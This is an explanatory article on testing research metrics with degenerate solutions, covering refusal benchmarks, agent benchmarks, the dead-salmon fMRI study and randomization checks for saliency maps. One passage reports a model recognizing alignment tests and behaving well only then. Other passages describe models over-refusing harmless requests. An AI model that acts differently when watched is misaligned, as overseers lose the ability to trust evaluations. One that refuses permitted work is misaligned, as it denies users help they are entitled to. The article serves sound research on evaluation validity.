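# Testing a Research Metric with Degenerate Solutions

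## What is a degenerate solution, and what can it show about a metric?

In research on AI systems, a degenerate solution is a method deliberately built so that it cannot do what a metric is meant to measure, and then tested on that metric. One example is a chatbot that refuses every request, tested on a metric that counts refusals of dangerous requests. Another is an "explanation" of a neural network that ignores the network. The metric passes a small test if such a method scores badly, but if it scores well, a good score is weaker evidence than it seemed that a serious method works.

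Such tests are needed because most of what people want to know about an AI system can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls a quantity of this kind a "construct", a term from social science, and contrasts it with a person's height, which anyone can measure with a tape. To study a construct, researchers choose a task and a scoring rule and use the resulting number as a proxy. For example, GSM8K is a well-known test made up of grade-school word problems. Its users care about multi-step mathematical reasoning, but its score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones.

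Researchers often don't check whether a metric measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks (standard tests) for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. About 78% of the articles defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested; the reviewers give "harmlessness" as an example. About 53% offered evidence that the score measures what it should, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

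Once a project has a metric, people begin to use it to guide their work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a case from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the insides of neural networks. For much of 2024, the team worked on sparse autoencoders, models that rewrite a network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The team hoped to get a readable account of whatever the network computes. It tracked how much error the rewriting left at a given level of sparsity, and found designs that lowered it. But it was unclear what a lower error meant for that goal, and the team now thinks it would have learned much faster by trying the method on concrete tasks.

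Concrete tasks can also mislead, a problem usually called Goodhart's law: a measure that people optimize stops being a good measure. The DeepMind team describes a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now". It would get a top score on a benchmark made of such cases but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly friendly reply to the team, argues that this risk applies to the whole task-based approach and grows with the effort people put into the task.

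A metric can also stop measuring what it is meant to measure even when nobody is deliberately optimizing for it. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%. According to the DeepMind team, the model had become much better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it did. After researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate was roughly 8%.

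### The terms

A *research metric* is a number that researchers use to judge whether a method has the property they care about, called the *target property*. The method may be a model, an agent that carries out tasks, or a technique for explaining what a network does.

A *degenerate solution* is a method built so that it cannot have the target property, which researchers run to see how well it scores. A *trivial baseline* is a simple method that may or may not have the property, which they run for comparison. For example, counting the words in an answer is a trivial baseline for lie detection. If it scores well, either the metric is lax or the method works, perhaps because liars give longer answers. Flipping a coin is a degenerate solution because it ignores the answer, so if it scores well, the metric is lax. Published papers use these terms loosely, and many of their "trivial baselines"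 are degenerate solutions by this definition.

The *null score* is the score, or the spread of scores, that degenerate solutions get on a metric. The spread matters because many degenerate solutions involve chance, so a single run could mislead. A *positive control* is a solution known to have the target property. A sound metric must give it a high score. Without a positive control, a metric that gave every method zero would look strict.

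### A model that refuses everything

Suppose a laboratory wants a chatbot that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and measures this by counting how many of 100 harmful prompts it refuses. (The numbers are invented.) A careful model refuses 96. A one-line program that prints "I can't help with that", whatever the input, refuses all 100, so it scores higher than the careful model.

Now the laboratory adds 100 harmless prompts. The careful model answers 93 and wrongly refuses 7, while the program answers none. Over all 200 prompts, the careful model is right 94.5% of the time and the program 50%. The laboratory could also score them by subtracting the refusal rate on harmless prompts from the rate on harmful ones. The careful model then gets 96 − 7 = 89 points and the program 100 − 100 = 0. A program that refuses nothing also gets 0, so a program that ignores the prompt gets the same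 score whether it refuses everything or nothing.

A solution is degenerate only relative to a target property. If the laboratory only wants a system that never gives dangerous help, the refusing program is flawless. Whoever builds a degenerate solution therefore has to write down the target property, which is one reason to do the exercise. Here, the exercise shows that the laboratory wanted more than a system that "refuses harmful requests".

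Real models can come close to the invented program. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put requests about protein design to 19 language models, including 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, each tried five times. Seven models tied by refusing all 75 times, but they differ widely on the harmless requests. The online results table from Applied Scientific Intelligence, the company behind the study, lists a 3% refusal rate on these for xAI's Grok 4.20 and 91% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. Subtracting as above gives 0.97 for Grok and 0.09 for Kimi, which is not far from the one-line program's zero.

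Kimi is an extreme case of a general pattern. Across the models in *SSP-Bench* (2026), those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless borderline questions, with a rank correlation of 0.836. A developer who judged progress only by refusals of harmful prompts would, on average, be moving towards the program that refuses everything.

Tests of AI agents can also reward doing nothing. τ-bench sets customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, and some are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o had managed 35%. Doing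 nothing succeeds much less often on the shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues put the impossible ones at 6%, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that doing nothing satisfies 5 of 115. Averaging the null scores for the two sets of tasks would hide how high the airline score is.

It is possible to build the null score into the metric. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) rescales each task's score as

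r = (s − b) / (a − b)

where s is the raw score, b is the score of answers that carry no information about the question (an empty string, say, or a random label), and a is the score that the correct answers themselves get. A system that delivers nothing lands at 0 and a perfect one at 1. Applied to the airline tasks, with b at 38% and a at 100%, the formula turns the GPT-4o agent's 35% into about −0.05.

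Sometimes b has to be chosen more carefully than by using an empty string. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) examines tests in which a model judges a piece of code with a security hole and, separately, the repaired version. The model gets a pair right by flagging the broken code and clearing the repaired code. The degenerate solution here is a twin of each model that flags code at random, at the model's own overall rate p. The twin gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%, when p is one half. It is equally likely to get the pair backwards, clearing the broken code and flagging the repaired code. If the score is the number of right pairs minus the number of backwards pairs, the twin's expected score is therefore zero. For 37 of the 68 models compared, the 95% interval around the real model's difference also included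 zero.

### How much a high score is worth

Bayes' rule quantifies how much a score above some threshold should change the odds that a method has the target property. The new odds are the odds before the test times a *likelihood ratio*, which is the share of methods with the property that score above the threshold, divided by the share of methods without the property that do.

These numbers are again invented. Suppose 90% of methods with the property score above the threshold, and someone initially gives a method a 50% chance of having the property. If 80% of degenerate solutions also score above the threshold, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.80, or about 1.1, and a high score raises the probability from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.80), or about 53%. If only 5% of degenerate solutions do, the ratio is 18 and the probability rises to about 95%. The same score for the same method is stronger evidence in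 the second case because fewer degenerate solutions score above the threshold.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Morcos and Leavitt review saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered to a network. They conclude that many of the methods for making these maps gave researchers the answer they wanted whether or not it was true. Such a method has a likelihood ratio of about one, because it is about as likely to give that answer when it is false as when it is true.

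The ratio also depends on its numerator, the share of sound methods that clear the threshold, which the positive control helps check. If only 10% of sound methods clear it and 5% of degenerate solutions do, the ratio is 2, and a high score raises the probability that a method is sound from 50% to 67%.

A high null score means that a method's score alone is weak evidence that the method works. It does not show that the method is bad. In the calculation above, the probability ended at 53%, slightly above where it began, so anyone who had other reasons to trust the method still has them. The method may also beat the null score by a wide margin. For example, an agent that completed 90% of the airline tasks would be completing many that the empty agent cannot.

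A low null score, by contrast, rules out one way the metric could fail. The ratio's denominator should cover every method that lacks the property, and degenerate solutions represent those methods poorly, because few published methods are as bad as random guessing. Suppose half of all failing methods fail blatantly and clear the threshold 5% of the time, while the other half fail more subtly and clear it 80% of the time. The average is 42.5%, so a high score raises the probability that a method has the property from 50% to about 68%, instead of to 95%. Nobody knows the real mix, so a low null score from one kind of degenerate solution is only limited reassurance.

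### The dead salmon

A well-known degenerate solution in science is a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the salmon into an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it which emotion each person was feeling. They then analysed the scan as many brain researchers did at the time, dividing the scanned volume into small cubes, called voxels, and testing whether each voxel's signal changed while a photograph was showing. The signal changed significantly in 16 of the 8,064 voxels, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

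The cause was the number of tests. Pure noise passes the threshold used, p < 0.001, about once in a thousand tests, which makes about 8 false alarms in 8,064 tests and about 130 in a typical scan of 130,000 voxels. Requiring several significant voxels side by side helps less than one might expect, because neighbouring voxels have similar signals and the noise tends to clump. The standard remedy is to correct for multiple comparisons. One type of correction limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole set, and another limits the expected share of false alarms among the findings. Bennett's team tried both, and no voxel was significant under either, even with the limit relaxed to 25%.

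All the major software packages included the remedy, but using it was optional. In a later journal article with the same title, Bennett and colleagues counted how many studies from 2008 had applied it. They found that 193 of 260 studies (74%) in the journal *NeuroImage* had done so, as had 9 of 42 at one conference poster session.

Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* reported that some bloggers took the result to mean that the fish was still thinking. Others could as easily have concluded that brain scanning is worthless, but Bennett and colleagues write that their journal article is not an accusation against functional imaging, and they ask for better standards. A finding from an uncorrected analysis may still be true. Bennett and colleagues also point out that correction does nothing about a separate error, in which researchers select voxels because they correlate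 strongly with something and then report how strong the correlation is. They warn that an overly strict correction discards real signals, a fault that scanning dead fish can't reveal.

For many questions about AI, the counterpart of the dead salmon is a network that has learned nothing. A neural network uses arithmetic to turn an input into an output. Its *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed, and its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes for a particular input. Before training, the weights have random values, a state called the *random initialization*. A network in this state still produces activations and outputs, so a researcher can run almost any method of analysis on it, but there is nothing learned in it to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists salmon-like results for several popular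 methods and proposes routinely running the same analysis on the same architecture with randomized weights, as a comparison. It describes eliminating such artifacts as "a very low bar".

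## How do randomization checks for saliency maps work, and which methods failed them?

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's output. If a network labels a photograph "bird", the map might be bright on the beak and wings and dark on the sky. People use these maps to debug networks and to check, for instance, that a diagnosis rests on the right part of a scan. For years they judged the methods for making the maps largely by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that a map can look convincing and still depend very little on what the network has learned.

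Two *randomization checks* test whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. The first compares a method's map for a trained network with its map after the researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers. The second compares the trained network's map with the map for a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. If the map depends on what the network learned, it should change a great deal in both checks.

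### Six ways to make a map

An image classifier turns a list of pixel values, x, into a score for each class. Call the score for one class S. Most of the methods in the 2018 study start from the *gradient*, which measures how fast S changes when each pixel changes slightly:

gradient map = ∂S/∂x

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the gradient as a local approximation of each pixel's coefficient, as if the network were a weighted sum of pixel values near the image being explained. Gradient maps usually look noisy.

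*Gradient⊙input* multiplies the gradient by the image, pixel by pixel (the symbol ⊙ stands for this kind of multiplication):

gradient⊙input map = x ⊙ ∂S/∂x

A pixel with the value 0 therefore gets 0 in the map, whatever the network.

*Integrated gradients* starts from a baseline image x̄, typically all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real image. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the difference between the two images:

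integrated gradients map = (x − x̄) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

This method is attractive partly because the values in the map add up to S(x) − S(x̄), the difference between the scores of the two images.

*Guided Backpropagation* changes how the computer calculates the gradient. Many networks contain ReLUs, units that output their input z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. To find a gradient, the computer works backwards from S through the layers, passing a signal R from each layer to the one before. At a ReLU, the ordinary calculation lets R through only if z was positive. Guided Backpropagation also deletes R if R itself is negative:

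new R = R × 1[z > 0] × 1[R > 0]

Here 1[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The resulting pictures are much cleaner than gradient maps, but the method can no longer show which pixels count against a class.

*GradCAM* works with the network's last convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter k produces a coarse grid A_k that records where its pattern occurs. GradCAM gives each grid a weight α_k, the average gradient of S over the grid's positions, and then adds up the weighted grids and removes negative values:

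GradCAM map = ReLU(Σ α_k A_k)

GradCAM gives a blurry patch over part of the image. *Guided GradCAM* gets finer detail by multiplying the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map.

### A picture that needs no network

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses only the image, not a network or training data, so its output can't depend on anything a network learned. This makes it a degenerate solution when used to explain a network's decision.

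Adebayo and colleagues placed edge-detector pictures next to saliency maps of the same photographs, and some of the pairs looked very similar. The edges often fall on the object that the network named, so a person who expects the network to recognize a bird by its outline will see the outline in the picture and take it as confirmation. The edge detector therefore does about as well as some published methods when judged by how plausible its pictures look.

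A saliency map that resembles an edge detector's output may still reflect the network, because image networks do use edges, as one of the referees noted in the reviews that NIPS published for *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). To tell whether a method depends on the network, researchers have to change the network and keep the image fixed. An edge detector then returns exactly the same picture, while a method that depends on the weights should return a different one.

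### Randomizing the weights

The *cascading* version of the parameter check runs as follows:

1. Make a saliency map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one that outputs the class scores, with random numbers, and make the map again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, make another map, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the first.

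In the *independent*, or layer-by-layer, version, the researchers randomize one layer at a time and keep the trained weights everywhere else. This shows which layers a map depends on. The cascade can't show this for the lower layers because it randomizes all the layers above them first.

For photographs, the team used Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled images. The cascade for this network had 17 stages. The team also trained two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). On MNIST, they reached test accuracies of 99.2% and 98.7%, respectively. The team drew the new random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

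Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps using four measures of similarity. Two are versions of Spearman's rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by value and compares the two orderings. It is 1 if the orderings agree, −1 if they are reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. The signed version ranks −5 below 1, while the absolute version drops the minus signs first and so ranks −5 above 1. The other two measures come from image processing, and the team used them only on ImageNet. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps, and the HOG measure compares the directions in which their brightness changes.

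The team also estimated a null score for these measures by comparing real maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average similarity was within 0.005 of zero for all four. This is a lenient comparison because two maps of the same photograph can share its shapes even when neither reflects the network.

Gradient and GradCAM maps passed the check. Both changed drastically once the top layer was random and stayed different from the original maps as lower layers were randomized too.

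Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the checks. Their maps hardly changed as the upper layers were randomized, even though those layers turn the network's intermediate results into a decision. The paper's appendix shows an example with an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones. The Guided Backpropagation map looks nearly the same whether the network is trained or has random weights.

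An early version of the paper called Guided Backpropagation completely invariant to the weights. A NIPS referee questioned the implementation, noting that the submitted Guided GradCAM maps matched the Guided Backpropagation maps pixel for pixel, even where GradCAM was zero and the product should have been zero too. Adebayo and colleagues later published a correction on the project's code page. The Guided Backpropagation map does not depend on the weights of the higher layers, but it becomes distorted when the lower layers are randomized. Even with every layer randomized, it still looks a lot like the input image. Adebayo and colleagues consider the paper's overall findings unchanged. The corrected result is still a failure, since a map can hardly explain a decision if it doesn't depend on the layers that produce that decision.

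Integrated gradients and gradient⊙input had mixed results. After several stages of the cascade, a person could still make out the bird in their maps, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG reflected this. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to about zero almost immediately. On Inception v3, its curves for both methods coincide with the curve for the plain gradient, which passed, so by that measure they did equally well.

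### Why the shape can survive when the signs do not

A model with two pixels is enough to show how this happens. Let the score be

f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and let the input be (3, 0.1), a bright pixel and a dark one. The gradient of this model is simply its weights, (w₁, w₂), so the gradient⊙input map is (3w₁, 0.1w₂). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the same map, because the gradient is constant along the path.

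Suppose the trained weights are (1, 1) and the random ones are (−0.5, 2).

| | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (= gradient map) | (1, 1) | (−0.5, 2) |
| Gradient⊙input map | (3, 0.1) | (−1.5, 0.2) |
| Larger value, with signs | first pixel | second pixel |
| Larger value, ignoring signs | first pixel | first pixel |

The bright pixel raises the score in one model and lowers it in the other, so the signed ranking reverses. But many saliency maps show only the size of each pixel's effect, not its sign. In those maps, the bright pixel ranks first for both models, and the two pictures look much the same.

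Most random weights would give the same order by size, which changes only if the second weight is more than 30 times as large as the first, ignoring signs. If both weights come from the same normal distribution centred on zero, that happens about 2% of the time. But the bright pixel's entry is negative half the time. In a real image with thousands of pixels, such random signs push the signed rank correlation towards zero, while the shared brightness of the image keeps the rank correlation of absolute values up.

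Adebayo and colleagues ran the same experiment on ImageNet photographs without a network. They multiplied each photograph by two unrelated sets of random numbers and compared the products, which stayed similar because the photograph dominated them. An image multiplied by noise is another degenerate solution, with the same weakness as the maps from randomized networks. The researchers concluded that methods close to gradient⊙input could mostly return the input when the gradient is noisy.

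The effect is strongest on MNIST, where the background is exactly zero and so stays zero in every such map. One NIPS referee thought this special treatment of zero was the real problem. Zero means no ink in a drawing of a digit, so giving those pixels no importance makes some sense, but in a photograph it means black, and a black pixel can matter as much as a white one.

### Randomizing the labels

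The second check randomizes the training labels instead of the weights. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels, so that one picture of a 3 might be labeled 7 and another 0. They then trained the small networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST until they got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right. A network can only do this by memorizing individual pictures, and its accuracy on new pictures was no better than guessing. The team compared saliency maps from these networks with maps from networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

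Unlike the network with random weights in the first check, the network in this one has learned something, but not how digits relate to their names. The authors compare the check to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a method's maps look the same afterwards, they did not explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. One referee was not entirely convinced, because the features that help a network memorize an image could also help classify it.

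The results resembled those of the first check. Gradient maps changed substantially, and so did those of *SmoothGrad*, which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. GradCAM maps became more disconnected. For integrated gradients and gradient⊙input, the signs changed but the shape of the digit remained visible. Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly, but for the network trained on shuffled labels they still marked most of the digit as evidence for the class, so anyone who saw only that map could have taken it for a reasonable explanation.

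### Why a random network can still draw the image

Part of the explanation is that a network's architecture, the way its units are connected, affects its output before any training. Adebayo and colleagues call this a *prior*. Earlier research had shown that untrained convolutional networks produce useful descriptions of images, and that such a network can remove noise from a picture after training on that picture alone. A map that doesn't depend on the weights may therefore still provide information about the architecture, which is rarely what its user wants to know.

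"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a simple network to show how architecture alone can produce edges in a saliency map. The network has one convolutional filter, followed by ReLUs whose outputs are summed. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter and on which nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform region, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and the gradient changes with it.

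A row of six pixels with the values 5, 5, 5, 9, 9, 9 illustrates this (the numbers are invented). Suppose a random filter computes −0.8 times the left pixel plus 0.5 times the right one. Between two 5s it gives −1.5, and between two 9s −2.7, so those ReLUs output zero. The result is positive only at the boundary, where it is −0.8 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 0.5. The gradient map of the row is (0, 0, −0.8, 0.5, 0, 0), which marks only the edge, although the filter was not trained to find edges. If both weights were positive, all the ReLUs would be active and the edge would not show.

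Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) developed a more complete theory for Guided Backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They studied a network with one layer of random filters, ReLUs and a final layer that sums the results using random weights. They proved that, with enough filters, the Guided Backpropagation map is approximately the input image, whichever class it is meant to explain. The ordinary gradient map of the same network is random noise.

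The proof follows the signal R backwards. Each filter w is applied to a small patch y of the image, and its output affects the class score through a final weight V. The ordinary gradient sums V × w over all the filters active on the patch. Because V is positive as often as negative, the contributions tend to cancel, leaving only noise. Guided Backpropagation deletes the negative values of V, so the contributions no longer cancel.

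What remains is roughly the average of the active filters, meaning those for which w · y is positive. If one thinks of the patch as an arrow and of the filters as arrows pointing in random directions, the active filters are the ones that point at least partly the same way as the patch. Their sideways components cancel out, and the average points along the patch itself:

average of w × 1[w · y > 0] = (c / √(2π)) × y / ‖y‖

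where c is the standard deviation of the random weights and ‖y‖ is the length of the arrow. Each patch thus comes back as a scaled copy of itself. Put back in their places, the overlapping patches form the picture.

Small patches help because a good average requires fewer random vectors when each vector has few components. For filters that cover 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, on the order of a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Nie and colleagues compared convolutional networks with a fully connected network, in which each unit receives the whole image. Even with 70,000 units and a shrunken image, the fully connected network produced a worse Guided Backpropagation map than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

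In a trained network the recovery is only partial, because the filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out of the map. The plain background disappears and the object stays, which makes the picture cleaner and probably more persuasive. But which patches remain hardly depends on the class. Nie and colleagues made maps for pairs of randomly chosen classes on 10,000 images in VGG-16, another image network. The gradient maps for the two classes differed far more than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the gradient map a lot but barely changed the Guided Backpropagation map.

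Their experiments with partly trained networks fit the correction that Adebayo and colleagues later made. Replacing the trained weights of VGG-16's final, fully connected layers with random ones made almost no difference to the Guided Backpropagation map. Randomizing only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, while randomizing only a late convolutional layer left it clean. So the map depends on which patches the convolutional layers have learned to let through, but very little on how the network uses those patches to choose a class.

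The theory also predicts that the effect should disappear in a network without ReLUs, because Guided Backpropagation deletes negative signals only at ReLUs. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the parameter check on three object detectors, using 15 images. On EfficientDet-D0, which has no ReLUs, Guided Backpropagation behaved like the plain gradient, and its maps turned to noise when the weights were random. The same method did badly on Faster R-CNN, an older network. They concluded that the outcome depends more on the network than on the saliency method, and that researchers should repeat the check for each combination of the two.

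### How researchers use the checks now

The parameter check is now routine in papers on saliency maps. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a standard metric with several variants, such as randomizing all the weights at once, one layer at a time, from the top down or from the bottom up. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting such methods, treats both checks as necessary but not sufficient. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute the original verdicts, arguing that the choice of tasks confounded them.

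Authors most often use the check to defend a new network or method. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, designed an image network that produces a saliency map as part of its calculation. When they randomized the network from the top down, the absolute rank correlation with the original map dropped below 0.5 at the first stage and then levelled off. They took this as a sign that the map shows what the model uses. *AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a small network for recognizing plant diseases, reports that randomizing the top of the network made the GradCAM maps almost uniform.

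Some authors report failures of the methods they use. In *FedXCrop*, Saini and Manikandan (2026) trained a network to recognize crop diseases without collecting the farms' images in one place, and ran the parameter check on GradCAM and SmoothGrad maps. SmoothGrad had done well in the 2018 study but partly failed here, with maps that depended substantially on the structure of the image rather than on what the classifier had learned. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) introduces SplitLRP and reports that the method's maps hardly changed when the last three layers of VGG-16 were random. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, close to what an edge detector would get.

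Whether a method passes can depend on how similarity is measured, as it did for integrated gradients in 2018. Even GradCAM, which passed, had one of the highest SSIM scores on Inception v3, along with the two methods that failed. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) gives another example, from a network for medical images. After full randomization, the network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which would suggest failure, but the top 10% of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, when chance would give 0.10. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values, because any two of them point in roughly the same direction.

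Other choices can hide or reveal a change. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten randomly chosen layers and scores the change as one minus the absolute value of the correlation between the maps, so a map in which every sign flipped would count as unchanged. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares both the maps and the backward calculations that produce them. Its distance measure separates trained networks from randomized ones even where the final maps look alike, so a map can discard differences present in the calculation.

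*GNN-VIEW* (2026) adds a stricter comparison than random noise could provide in 2018. It randomizes the weights of a weather model similar to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's forecasting network, five times with different seeds. It then compares the trained model's maps with the random models' maps, the random models' maps with one another, and both kinds of map with the input data. If two random models produced similar maps, the similarity would have to come from the input or the architecture, and a researcher could subtract that much from any similarity between the trained and random models' maps. Integrated gradients and gradient⊙input both did well in these tests, for a forecast of Hurricane Laura and for 100 other predictions, half of them chosen because the model's errors were largest.

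## What do passing and failing a randomization check prove?

If a saliency map hardly changes in a randomization check, that suggests, but doesn't prove, that the map doesn't depend on what the network learned. The similarity measure may count a resemblance that means little, the test images may leave only one sensible thing to highlight, or the randomized network may still work much like the trained one. Passing doesn't prove that a map reflects what the network learned either, because random noise also passes.

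### The similarity measure

The dispute over measurement began before the full 2018 study. In a short workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that random networks produce maps much like those of trained networks. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They argued that the resemblance on MNIST came from how the team had measured it.

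Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black. They are 0 in every integrated gradients map, and these shared zeros raise the rank correlation between maps. Sundararajan and Taly showed this effect with two lists of random positive numbers. When half of the entries were zero in both lists, the rank correlation was above 0.8, although the other entries were unrelated.

They then compared only the pixels that weren't black. Over 50 images, the rank correlation of absolute values dropped sharply once the output layer was random and levelled off at about 0.4. Two maps made by multiplying the same image by unrelated random numbers have an average correlation of 0.42, so 0.4 is roughly the null score. When they kept all the pixels and the signs, the correlation fell to zero.

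Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the workshop paper had failed to show that integrated gradients is untrustworthy. In the full study, Adebayo and colleagues reported correlations both with and without signs, so integrated gradients got a mixed result. Which correlation matters depends on whether people use maps with signs. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people usually look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and many pictures leave out the signs. The problem with zeros still comes up. *GNN-VIEW* uses Pearson's correlation because the many values close to zero in its maps would inflate a rank correlation.

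In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021), Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues ran the cascade on an Inception network, using integrated gradients with and without its multiplier, x − x̄. Without the multiplier, the maps looked random from the third stage on, and their SSIM was about half that of the maps made with it. Both versions did well by rank correlation, as in the 2018 study.

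Integrated gradients also did well on text. The team used BERT, a language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. BERT represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, and the team scored each one by adding up the integrated gradients values for its list. After randomization, the median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero, with or without the multiplier. Kokhlikyan and colleagues think this is because positive and negative values cancel in the sum, and because these lists, unlike photographs, have no strong visual structure for the multiplier to carry over.

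How researchers draw the random weights may also matter. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used Xavier initialization, a common method that scales the weights to the size of each layer. It seems to have made the Inception network's output less smooth, so that the gradients became noisier and their average along the path less accurate. Some of the change that counts towards a pass may therefore be numerical error.

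A more recent example is SplitLRP, the method from *Hidden Monotonicity*. Rank correlation and HOG showed almost no change in its maps, but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56, so someone who had measured only SSIM could have reported a respectable result.

### The choice of task

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the images used in the check. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A good map for a trained network should mark the digit, and a map for a random network may well mark it too, because random networks preserve much of an image's structure. The two maps can therefore be similar even if the method depends on the network. ImageNet photographs often show one centred object, so they may have the same problem.

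In the language of causal inference, the task is a confounder: it determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers test it on. Yona and Greenfeld therefore define the effect of the network on the map of an image x as an average over tasks t:

effect = Σ [S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′)] × P(t | x)

Here S is the saliency map, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and P(t | x) is the probability of the task given the image. The original check covers only the natural task for each set of images. Yona and Greenfeld added tasks for which the right map should differ from a random network's map:

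- They deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from damaged ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99% accuracy.
- They put two small ImageNet photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The correct label always came from the first of two groups of classes, here the espresso, so the network had to ignore the baboon. It reached an accuracy of about 77%.

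Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both passed. In the example maps for the last two tasks, both methods highlighted the object that determined the label, while the maps for a random network covered both objects. The evidence is examples like these, without similarity scores, but the right answer is known because the researchers built it into the task.

Yona and Greenfeld's result refutes the idea that Guided Backpropagation ignores the network entirely. It is consistent with the corrected 2018 result that the map hardly depends on the upper layers, because they compared trained networks with wholly random ones, and a method that depended only on the lower layers could pass that test. Their networks had also learned to disregard one of the two objects, and the lower layers may have stopped responding to it. The test would be harder with a network that recognizes both objects, because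 the map would have to show which one supports a particular class. Nie and colleagues got very similar Guided Backpropagation maps for different classes, which suggests that the method would do badly on that test.

### How much should a map change?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two tests that ranked explanation methods differently. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they blurred the 30 patches that a map rated most important, one after another, and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation did much better on this test than plain gradients, gradient⊙input and integrated gradients, although it does worse on the randomization check. Several variants of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the class score back through the network and divides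 it among the units that contributed to it, also did much better than those three methods on the blurring test.

The blurring test is not a perfect judge. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that it creates unnatural images, and an edge detector might do well on it too. But they also give a reason why a faithful map could do badly in the early stages of the cascade, when only the upper layers are random. Write the network as

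f(x) = g(φ(x))

where φ stands for the trained lower layers and g for the random upper ones. If φ doesn't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, then no g can respond to it, and a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after randomization. The team saw this in VGG-16 when they randomized everything above layer 12. The LRP maps kept the outline of a fish and a golf ball, while the lake and the grass stayed unimportant.

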